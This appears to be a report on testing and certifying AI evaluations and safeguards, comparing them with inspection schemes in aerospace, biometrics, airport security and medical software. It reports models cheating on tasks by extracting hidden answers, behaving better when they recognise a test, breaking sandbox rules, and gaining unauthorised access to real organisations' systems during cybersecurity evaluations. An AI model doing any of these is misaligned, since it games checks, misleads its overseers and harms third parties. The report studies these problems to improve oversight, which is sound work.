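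Some of the broken tasks were too easy because their tests were weak enough for an incomplete fix to pass. Weak tests were the problem the engineers named most often for 9.4% of the set, but the agents found this fault in only 4.1%. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model at 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

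The research group Epoch AI had similar trouble with FrontierMath, a set of problems that take mathematicians hours or days. A May 2026 notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the group eventually corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted all 350. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the new version shows a significant increase in AI mathematical ability. Newer models may explain part of that increase, but the corrections may have contributed too, because a wrong answer key marks correct solutions as failures.

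### From coding tests to safety tests

These error rates do not carry over to tests of, say, weapons knowledge, which have different authors and graders. But experts had reviewed all three sets, and many faults still came to light after outsiders and competing developers had used the tasks for months. Tests of dangerous abilities get less of this scrutiny if the developer keeps the tasks secret, as it may have good reason to do.

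A grader that rejects correct work can change a safety decision. In a hypothetical case, a developer must add safeguards once a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, but the grader rejects correct solutions on 30% of the tasks. A model able to solve 80% of them would score only 56% and could be sold without the safeguards. In an evaluation of behaviour, weak tests like those in SWE-bench Pro would be a worse fault than rejecting correct work, because a model could pass without behaving well.

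Memorised answers raise a capability score, which errs on the side of caution in a release decision. In a behaviour test, they may make a model look safer than it is. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), found that knowledge about evaluations picked up in training may make a model act more safely, even when its reasoning does not mention a test.

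### Scoring a model that cheats

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to measure its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR (2026) had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts exploiting bugs in the environment and using strategies that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

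| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Each way of scoring attempts in which a model cheats has a drawback. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

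METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion may well be right, but it came from judgement, not from the measurement. Under a 40-hour limit, Sol would have passed with one treatment of cheating and failed with the other two, on the same runs. A performance standard therefore has to specify, before the test begins, how cheating will be treated. It should also require testers to report how often the model cheated and with which prompts, since METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions affects the rate.

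Testers also have to detect cheating. In a revised system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 83.97% to 83.73% after a better filter found three more unintended solutions. Anthropic marked those three as wrong without rerunning the problems. In a multi-agent version of the test, the filter found 11 such solutions. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the system still solved 8. The two corrections followed different rules. The score changes are tiny, but a model close to a threshold could pass under one rule and fail under the other.

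### Open connections and short deadlines

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six runs, in which models got onto the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the environment. The earliest incidents dated from April. Neither company had noticed the open connection, and the first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

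The models mistook the real systems for part of the exercise for much of each run. One older model continued even after identifying its target as real, while the newest one stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, so an auditor who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had only a 4% chance of seeing one of the six. A proof test would have taken less work. In such a test, a program inside the environment tries every route to the outside before each evaluation, and the evaluation starts only if all of them are closed. Anthropic also lists network path checks and live log monitoring among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

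The incidents also affected Anthropic's risk assessment of later models. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of catastrophic harm as low instead of very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

Testers need enough time as well as a secure environment. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, had four business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release, one fewer than agreed, and reduced the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. A low score after four days is weak evidence about what determined users could get from the model in a year.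 A standard can set a minimum number of working days, and a pipeline that falls short should return "not tested" instead of "passed".

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model then behaves differently from how it would in use, its measured performance can be too high or too low.

Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. Test attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly guessed that it should respect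 warnings, but 22.8% of the time when it thought it was supposed to resist malicious instructions. The researchers could match test cases to real ones only approximately, but this pipeline seems to have made the models look worse than they were.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports a quick experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of a task with a tempting shortcut. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence reduced the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. A pipeline that Fable 5.2 recognises might therefore show about a fifth of its usual cheating, and understating cheating is more dangerous than overstating it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment.

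Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, broke the rules of a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. This improvement is hard to interpret because the article also reports that both 5.2 models voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Training may have made the model more careful, better at spotting tests, or both.

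Anthropic also looked for awareness in the models' internal activations. In 43% of audit transcripts, a grader concluded that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices became safer or less safe, or by how much, which anyone would need to know to correct the test results.

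Researchers can estimate how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by suppressing the activations that represent a test and running the evaluation again. When Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6, some forms of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Knecht and colleagues (2026), cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, found a smaller effect. When they added or removed statements of awareness in the reasoning of openly available models, the answers changed slightly at most. However, such statements may be a poor guide to whether a model is aware. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the non-profit laboratory Transluce, found that models adapt to the person they think they are talking to. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that older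 models sometimes revealed this in their reasoning but newer ones no longer do.

Even the ranking of models by their awareness of being tested is unstable. Researchers usually measure this awareness by showing a model transcripts from tests and from ordinary use, and counting how often it tells them apart. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), from LASR Labs, found that 11.25% of the variance in the results came from which model produced the ordinary transcripts, and that changing that model could reorder the ranking.

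*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes adding an audit to an existing evaluation. The audit produces a restricted claim instead of a score. For Fable 5.2, such a claim might be that it cheated in 7% of runs when told about the benchmark and in 34% otherwise. The audit prioritises differences in behaviour because outsiders can measure them without access to the model's internals.

### Planting a known fault

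A verifier can test a whole evaluation pipeline by giving it models with known faults, as airport security tests screeners by slipping fake threats into baggage. For example, the verifier might train 20 models to show a fault, such as cheating or concealing a dangerous skill, and mix them with 20 sound ones. The developer's staff then run their usual evaluation without knowing which are which. To pass, the pipeline must detect at least 19 of the 20 faulty models.

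If it detects exactly 19, the estimated detection rate is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from 75% to 99.9%. The pipeline could be missing a quarter of such models. The rule also separates good pipelines from mediocre ones rather poorly:

| True detection rate | Chance of detecting at least 19 of 20 |
|---|---|
| 75% | 2% |
| 80% | 7% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 95% | 74% |
| 99% | 98% |

If the standard allows one miss, the verifier needs 46 faulty models to show with 95% confidence that the detection rate is above 90%, the SIL 1 boundary, and 93 to show that it is above 95%. Near-copies of a faulty model add little evidence, as with reworded requests. If all the models come from only four faults, detecting every model may show only that the rate is above 47%.

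The audit includes 20 sound models because a pipeline that flags every model would detect all 20 faults. If the audited pipeline flags none of the sound models, its false-positive rate is probably below 14%.

The 95% figure is for planted faults, and natural ones may be harder to find. People who plant a fault want to be sure it is there, so they tend to train the model until the fault shows up reliably. A fault that arises in ordinary training may appear once in a thousand runs, or only in a situation that no tester thought of. Planted faults are also limited to kinds that somebody already worries about.

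Researchers are trying to make models with deliberately trained faults more realistic. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to recognise tests without mentioning them in its reasoning. An earlier model of this kind signalled that it had recognised a test through a habit in the code it wrote, so it was useful only for programming tasks. The new one works across subjects and infers a test from cues in the prompt instead of a trained trigger. It is closer to a natural case, but researchers still chose the fault and trained the model to show it.

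Evaluation pipelines can also be tested on recorded incidents instead of planted faults. OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved in internal use, this time with a new monitoring system switched on. The system caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. These faults were natural, but somebody had already noticed each one. A pipeline that does well on both planted and recorded faults has passed a harder test than either alone, though it could still miss a fault that nobody has imagined or seen.

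### Repeating, comparing and updating

Detecting rare faults requires repeated runs. If a model misbehaves in 2% of runs, 50 runs have a 64% chance of showing it, and 149 runs are needed for a 95% chance. A planted fault that appears in most runs would turn up in the first two or three, so a pipeline could detect 19 of 20 planted faults with far too few runs to find a rare natural one. The standard should set the number of runs according to the rarest behaviour the pipeline is supposed to detect.

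Graders need their own check. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' fault categories in 74% of cases. Raw agreement can be misleading when most cases are harmless, because two graders who each flag a random 10% of cases will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

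Although the observed agreement is 91%, κ is only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Graders can also make the same mistakes, so the developer has to mix in transcripts whose correct marks are known, as it would to check labellers.

Independent replication can reveal choices that the first team made unknowingly. A second team receives the written procedure and the model, and repeats the evaluation without seeing the first result. If the two results fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the cautious rule is to treat the model as dangerous until someone explains the difference. Reviewers can also examine the pipeline directly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, agreed in November 2026, to study how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

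Finally, a pipeline needs change control. Any change to the tasks, prompts, tools, grader or threshold creates a new version, and the developer repeats the planted-fault test before relying on that version. Epoch kept the old version of FrontierMath available after correcting it, so others can compare scores between versions. The developer should also repeat the test for a new model, even if the pipeline stays the same. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats evaluation awareness as a question of whether results hold outside the test, and Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that an environment one generation of models finds realistic may look artificial to the next. The developer then has to plant the faults in models of the new generation, because older ones might not notice that they are being tested.

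## Certified detectors in other fields

Aerospace companies were testing inspectors on parts with known cracks in the early 1970s, much as a verifier might plant faulty models in an evaluation pipeline. Fingerprint sensors, airport scanners and medical software also get some cases wrong, and each has a formal scheme for deciding whether it is good enough to use.

### Cracks in metal

Non-destructive testing looks for flaws in a part without damaging it, for example with ultrasound. *Data Points*, a column from the American standards body ASTM, gives a typical aerospace requirement. The inspector must demonstrate with 95% confidence that they find cracks of a given critical size at least 90% of the time.

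An inspector who finds exactly 90% of such cracks has a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of finding 29 out of 29. The chance of finding 28 out of 28 is 5.2%, which is slightly too high, so 29 detections in 29 trials is the shortest test that meets the requirement. Even good inspectors often fail it. Someone who finds 95% of cracks passes only 23% of the time, and someone who finds 99% passes 75% of the time.

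AFGROW, a website on crack growth and damage tolerance, explains that NASA uses this kind of single-size test to qualify vendors. The US Air Force prefers to test cracks of many sizes and fit a curve for the probability of detection (POD). A common form is

POD(a) = 1 / (1 + (a₅₀/a)ᵏ)

where a is the crack size, a₅₀ is the size that inspectors find half the time, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. With invented values of 0.8 mm for a₅₀ and 4 for k, inspectors find 6% of cracks of 0.4 mm, 90% of cracks of 1.4 mm and 98% of cracks of 2 mm. The size in the standard would be somewhat larger than 1.4 mm, to allow for sampling error in the fitted curve.

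Under ASTM's *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data*, a result applies only to a specific set of examination parameters, so a different alloy or instrument setting would need new evidence. Such documents differ in legal force. The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009) is a widely used handbook, but its foreword states that contractors need not comply with it even if someone cites it as a requirement. NASA's *Nondestructive Evaluation Requirements for Fracture-Critical Metallic Components* (2023), which covers spaceflight hardware, is a full technical standard.

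NASA publishes standard flaw sizes that it considers large enough for most trained and certified inspectors to find at the required rate, and it lets those inspectors work without an individual detection test. The sizes date from the Space Shuttle programme of the early 1970s, and NASA describes the account of their exact origin as anecdotal. When NASA engineers traced the old studies in 2022, they found problems with how the researchers had made the test cracks, chosen their sizes and analysed the results. Most of the standard sizes did not have the 90% detection rate that NASA had attributed to them, and modern analysis would give larger sizes.

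The sizes had still served many programmes successfully, partly because spaceflight hardware does not depend on inspection alone. ASNT's *NASA Explores Data-Driven Approach to Risk-Informed NDE for Spaceflight Hardware* explains that NASA's fracture-control standard also requires design, analysis, testing and tracking of critical parts. Engineers assume that a part may contain flaws too small for the inspection to find, and design it to survive them.

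### Fingerprints and faces

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association, sets standards for logging in without a password. Accredited laboratories test biometric products against the alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), and the alliance certifies those that pass. The document limits three error rates. The false reject rate is the share of genuine attempts that the product refuses. The false accept rate is the share of attempts by other people, using their own finger or face, that it accepts. The third rate covers deliberate fakes, such as a moulded fingerprint or a photograph. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 (2023) defines how to test and report resistance to fakes, and the alliance sets the pass marks.

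| Level | Subjects in the matching test | False accept limit | False reject limit | Limit for each kind of fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 15% |
| 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 7% |

These limits come from the document's summary table. A later passage gives the 0.01% limit for levels 2 and 2+ instead of 1+ and 2+. The table is almost certainly right, because 25 subjects are too few to show a rate of 0.01%.

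The laboratory gets many comparisons from few subjects by matching each subject's samples against everyone else's stored record. This gives 300 pairs from 25 subjects and 29,890 from 245, close to the 299 and 29,956 error-free cases needed to meet error-rate limits of 1% and 0.01% at 95% confidence. The pairs overlap, so they are weaker evidence than independent cases, and FIDO requires only that the upper end of an 80% confidence interval stay below the limit. Pairing still greatly reduces the number of subjects needed. Testers of a classifier cannot use this method, because comparing 245 harmful requests with one another does not produce new ones.

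At levels 1 and 2, the vendor must also claim a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000 or better, based on its own data. The laboratory reviews the vendor's report and checks that the results of its own 25-person test are consistent with the claim. Together, the vendor's data and the laboratory's test support a stronger claim than the test could alone.

The laboratory tests 14 kinds of fake and applies the 7% limit to each kind separately. Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime* reports that a fingerprint sensor accepted less than 1% of fakes in 2,100 attempts. That total is consistent with 15 subjects and ten attempts per subject with each kind of fake, or 150 attempts per kind. A product could accept 10 of the 150 and still pass, although its true acceptance rate for that kind might be as high as 11%.

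The vendor chooses one threshold and must keep it for all three error rates. Otherwise it could use a strict threshold in tests with fakes and a lenient one in tests with genuine users. A standard for classifiers likewise needs to require that recall and false alarms be measured at the same threshold.

The certificate covers the whole chain from sensor to decision, in configurations that the vendor lists, such as different thicknesses of glass. A configuration outside the list needs its own evidence. Since 2021, certification has also included the threshold and the test environment (FIDO Alliance, 2024). The requirements limit how many fingers a user may register, because each one gives a stranger another chance of a match. If the false accept rate for one finger is 1 in 50,000, the combined rate for five fingers is just under the permitted 1 in 10,000, and a sixth would exceed it.

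Certification against an opponent is therefore possible, but it protects less than the word "certified" may suggest. For remote identity checks by face, FIDO allows up to five tries and requires the product to accept each kind of fake no more than 7% of the time. If each try had an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker with a suitable fake would get through within five tries about 30% of the time.

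The list of fakes also has to be updated as attackers change their methods. FIDO added deepfake videos to its tests in 2023. An attacker can also bypass the camera by feeding a video directly into the software. The laboratory checks only that the vendor has documented its protections against this injection attack. FIDO says that future versions of the tests may include an attempt to break in.

### Explosives at airports

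The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sets detection standards for airport scanners. A standard specifies the prohibited items, a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate, according to *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The rates are secret. In 2016 TSA drew up a ranked list of more than 300 explosives that attackers were most likely to use.

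Before TSA buys a new type of scanner, a government laboratory tests it under controlled conditions. TSA may then try it out at selected airports. The new standards that GAO reviewed took two to seven years to put into use.

The certificate applied to the equipment as the manufacturer had submitted it, and TSA had no requirement to retest machines' detection performance once they were in airports. In 2015 and 2016 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, retested a sample of bottle scanners and trace detectors, which detect tiny residues of explosives, in the laboratory. Some machines of both types no longer met their limits for detection, false alarms or both, and one trace detector's detection rate was far below the requirement. TSA officials blamed poor maintenance.

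Screeners had been calibrating the machines regularly, but calibration shows only that a machine is minimally operational. A baggage scanner passes if it correctly displays test items of known density, even if it has become worse at detecting explosives. The National Research Council's *Configuration Management and Performance Verification of Explosives-Detection Systems* (1998) had described a better method years earlier, in which scanners are tested daily with an article containing several simulated explosives packed among materials like clothes and food. It also describes a secondary set of test bags. A scanner's detection and false-alarm rates are measured on both this set and the one used for certification.

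TSA has since adopted a policy of reviewing each type of equipment every two to three years. It cannot test with live explosives in an airport, so it measures parts of the detection process, such as image quality. In its February 2026 update, GAO still rated TSA's implementation of these reviews as partially complete, more than six years after recommending them.

Threat image projection tests screeners by inserting a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and recording whether the screener notices it. This measures the screener's recall during ordinary work, but not the scanner's, because the pictured object never went through the machine. GAO listed X-ray machines of this kind as older equipment that TSA was phasing out. An AI developer could use the same method to test the people who review its classifier's alarms.

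Covert tests cover the whole checkpoint, including the officers. In tests that became public in 2015, undercover DHS teams got weapons or fake explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 trials, according to Fortune (2015). In one trial the metal detector worked, as OpenAI's security tool did before the Hugging Face break-in, but the officers who patted down the tester missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

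Two years later, Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, reported another round of tests in which the TSA failed more than half the time. When asked whether the failure rate was 80%, their source replied, "You are in the ballpark." Both figures come from press reports because the TSA treats covert test results as classified or sensitive. The testers were trying to beat the system and presumably knew its procedures well, so less prepared smugglers might have been caught more often.

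A change in procedure can undermine a scanner's certificate even when the scanner stays the same. In July 2025, for example, DHS allowed passengers to keep their shoes on during screening. WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026) reports that the department's inspector general then ran covert tests and found that the scanners could not screen shoes effectively.

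The finding then did not reach the people who could act on it. CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, which draws on the inspector general's correspondence, reports that DHS restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership. The inspector general issued the final report on 1 November 2025, and the department was legally required to respond formally within 90 days, but it had not done so by late March 2026. The UK offshore scheme, by contrast, requires the operator to act on a verifier's finding and record the outcome.

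### Medical software that changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including AI software, before they go on sale. It doesn't set a single minimum detection rate for all devices. Manufacturers have to present evidence for a stated medical use, so the minimum depends on the disease and on what doctors do with the result.

Retraining the AI model in a medical device produces a version that the FDA has not reviewed. In August 2025 the agency issued the current edition of its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. Under such a plan, the manufacturer gets approval in advance for certain kinds of change and need not submit a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The plan consists of the planned modifications, the methods for developing and validating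 them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

Suppose a company sells software that marks possible wrist fractures on X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining every three months on new images from the same types of X-ray machine. Each version would have to find at least 92% of fractures and wrongly flag no more than 8% of healthy wrists (both figures are invented) when tested on images not used in training. The company could not release a version that fell short, and it would probably need a new submission to extend the software to ankles.

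The manufacturer runs these tests itself, so the scheme relies on assurance after the initial review. The scheme also handles changes in the software better than changes in patients or hospitals. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public for practical ways to measure AI devices in use, including how to detect "changes in input and output", according to Newberger (2025), in *Request for Comments*. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* lists performance measures and human expert review among the topics. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* is for discussion and is not draft guidance. The agency had a process for approving updates while it was still asking how to tell when a device needs one. This matters because hospitals kept using the old Epic sepsis model for years after it did poorly in an external test.

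### How far the comparison goes

| | Metal parts | Biometrics | Airport explosives | Medical AI | AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable physical features | Crack size, shape and material | Fingers and faces; fakes improve | Density and chemistry; hiding places vary | Signs of disease; patients and care change | Few in language; some in an agent's actions |
| Closed list of threats | Known flaw types | 14 kinds of fake per test | Ranked list of explosives | Stated medical condition | Types of harm, but not ways of asking |
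| Secret test set | Inspector is not told where the cracks are | Laboratory controls the samples | Government controls the tests | Depends on the study | Possible, if the developer cannot see it |
| Limits on use | Material, method and flaw size | Listed configurations and few tries | Screening procedures | Stated patients and purpose | Account closures, if new accounts are hard to get |
| Product change | Usually slow | New configurations need evidence | Years | Updates under a plan | Sometimes daily |

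Crack size is the most useful physical feature in the table because it separates the cracks an inspector must find from those the part can survive. Harmful requests have no such scale, and a more dangerous request is not necessarily easier to detect. The nearest equivalent is the effort needed to defeat a safeguard, but unlike the difficulty of finding a crack, that effort can drop sharply once someone shares a jailbreak.

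Certification suits monitors of agents better than text classifiers when the harm requires a particular action. If an agent in a closed test environment contacts an outside server, the connection exists however the agent describes it, so a certificate for detecting such connections would be fairly similar to one for detecting cracks. That similarity would not extend to a certificate for detecting deception in an agent's reasoning, because a new model may express the deception differently or leave it out of its reasoning.

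A list of threats makes certification easier, but it also limits what the certificate covers. A laboratory could test a classifier against 14 named kinds of jailbreak and require it to stop at least 93% of each, as FIDO does with fakes. That would be useful to customers, but they would learn nothing about a fifteenth kind, and attackers can read the list too. FIDO revises its requirements roughly once a year, while participants in Anthropic's public challenge needed less than a week to get past the safeguards on all eight questions.

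Keeping the test secret is mostly a practical matter. For some software products tested remotely, FIDO gives the laboratory exclusive access during the test and forbids it from sharing the test images with the vendor. A developer could give a laboratory the same kind of access to a separate text classifier. A probe is harder to test this way because it needs the main model's activations. The laboratory would have to run that model itself or work inside the developer's systems, where the developer might see the test requests.

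Limits on use also carry over only partly to AI safeguards. Allowing five tries per account tightly restricts an attacker who needs one particular person's account, but someone who wants dangerous information from a chatbot can use any account.

The FDA's change control plans offer the most direct way to handle rapid retraining. Under a similar plan, a certifier could let a developer add newly found jailbreaks to the training data without a full review, if each new version met fixed limits on misses and false alarms before release. The plan would not cover a new hazard or a new main model. The developer cannot know in advance which attacks it will have to fix, so the plan would define the kind of change allowed instead of listing every example.

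The case for certifying AI safeguards is stronger than their error rates alone suggest. Aerospace companies accept inspectors who miss up to 10% of cracks at the critical size, and FIDO's lower biometric certification levels allow a product to accept up to 15% of some types of fakes. By comparison, the 2025 Constitutional Classifiers let through 4.4% of held-out jailbreak attempts. Biometric certification also shows that laboratories can set limits, repeat tests and issue certificates for products that face deliberate attackers.

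These schemes may also work because their targets vary less. A fake finger has to imitate a particular person's finger and get past a physical sensor. The maker of an explosive can change its density and chemical composition only so far. But people can reword a request to a chatbot without limit. If so, a 7% limit on accepted fakes is reasonable for a phone, but we can infer little from it about what a 7% miss rate would mean for a chatbot.

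The airport record complicates this second view, because the checkpoints did badly even though their targets are fairly stable. Poor maintenance, a missed pat-down and a finding withheld from TSA's leaders have little to do with how much explosives vary. AI developers could make all of these mistakes even if their targets were more predictable. The biometric scheme gives the first view only limited support, because FIDO's pass marks apply to laboratory tests and don't measure how often criminals defeat certified products.

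The difference in targets still seems to rule out certifying the broadest claims. None of the four schemes certifies that a detector will catch attacks nobody has listed. Certification is more plausible for a narrower claim, such as the miss rate of one classifier version on named kinds of attack, at a stated threshold and with a set limit on attempts. The certificate would also need to expire early, since a new kind of jailbreak can spread well within the two or three years TSA allows between reviews.

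## Expert reviews, standards and audits of AI safeguards

A certifier needs a written standard to check a safeguard against, and so far AI developers have mostly written their own. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will identify and control catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. Outside experts have since compared twelve of these frameworks with practices in older industries, and another group has reviewed one developer's safety case.

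### Risk owners and control thresholds

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe what a developer's framework should contain in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Most of them work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. In their scheme, the developer first sets a risk tolerance, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure.

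The developer then chooses two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as the model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed. The developer pairs their thresholds, so that once the model reaches a given risk score, the safeguards must reach a given control score. If they cannot, the developer stops development until they can. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model that solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking problems, needs protection at a stated security level to keep the yearly risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1%.

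The tolerance, the model's ability and the quality of the safeguards are linked, so fixing any two determines the third. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer tolerates a 1% chance a year of contributing to a serious attack. Attackers make 100 determined attempts a year, and each attempt that gets past the classifier has a 1 in 500 chance of ending in an attack. If the classifier misses a share m of the attempts, the expected number of attacks a year is

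100 × m × 0.002 = 0.2m

This stays below 0.01 as long as m is below 5%. If a more capable model raises the chance from 1 in 500 to 1 in 100, the limit on the miss rate falls to 1%, and the number of error-free test cases needed to show that the safeguard meets it rises from 59 to 299.

The 1 in 500 figure is the weak point because nobody can measure it. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts in several rounds, for example on which hacking task a model would have to master before criminals became noticeably more likely to succeed. They accept that it is still hard to quantify the link between capabilities and risks.

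The risk register in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* lists each risk with its indicators, thresholds, plan of action and risk owner, the person responsible for managing it. Senior managers own the risks. A chief risk officer advises and challenges them but owns none, and auditors outside both groups check the work. A risk owner has a broader job than a barrier owner, since the owner of the cyberattack risk might depend on a dozen classifiers and monitors. Mining companies that follow ICMM's guide appoint both risk owners and barrier owners, and an AI developer would probably need to do the same.

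### Scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, turned this scheme into 65 weighted criteria and scored the twelve published frameworks on them. Each criterion has a checklist, and a framework gets 0% if it never mentions the subject, 25% if it partly covers it, and 100% if it is exemplary. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Two researchers split the first round of scoring, and two others reviewed all 780 scores for consistency.

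Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The criteria that matter most for a performance standard produced these results:

| What the framework should contain | Highest score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk owners | 75% (Microsoft) | Nine of the twelve at 25% or below |
| A numerical limit for safeguards against misuse | 10% | None above 10% |
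| Proof that these safeguards reach their threshold | 25% (six companies) | The other six lower |
| An outside check of these safeguards | 25% (OpenAI and G42) | No other company describes one |
| An outside audit | 90% (G42) | Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0% | All at 0% |

No company had a numerical limit, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts may succeed. Anthropic came fairly close with a verbal standard that attackers with realistic resources should be highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. A tester would still have to decide what "realistic", "highly unlikely" and "consistently" mean, so two testers could reach opposite verdicts on the same classifier. HSE's inspectors had found the same fault in offshore performance standards that nobody could measure.

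Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model. The frameworks are therefore clearer about how companies decide than about what measured result would stop a release.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies on what they had written rather than what they did, so a company with good unpublished practices would score badly and one that broke its promises could score well. xAI, for instance, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The criteria also reward a company for having a threshold even if it is far too lenient. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%, so the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means little.

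SaferAI wrote the scheme and did the scoring, and it also helped G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, write the framework that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check them. Another assessment, AI Lab Watch, rated Google DeepMind far above Meta, while this one rated them almost equally. The results differ because AI Lab Watch looked at more than the frameworks. Anthropic's scores are based on its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

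### A sample standard for one classifier

The hypothetical standard below applies the idea of owners and control thresholds to a single safeguard, the classifiers that stop a chatbot from helping with chemical weapons. Its figures are invented, although the 5% limit on misses matches the calculation above.

| Entry | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of safeguards, by name, with a named deputy; neither is responsible for launch dates |
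| When it applies | The model gives novices substantial help in the capability evaluation |
| Scope | One version of the input and output classifiers, tested together at one threshold, on one version of the main model, for ten named kinds of request in English |
| Recall | At least 95% for every kind; the test has 500 new, independent requests of each kind and allows 12 misses per kind |
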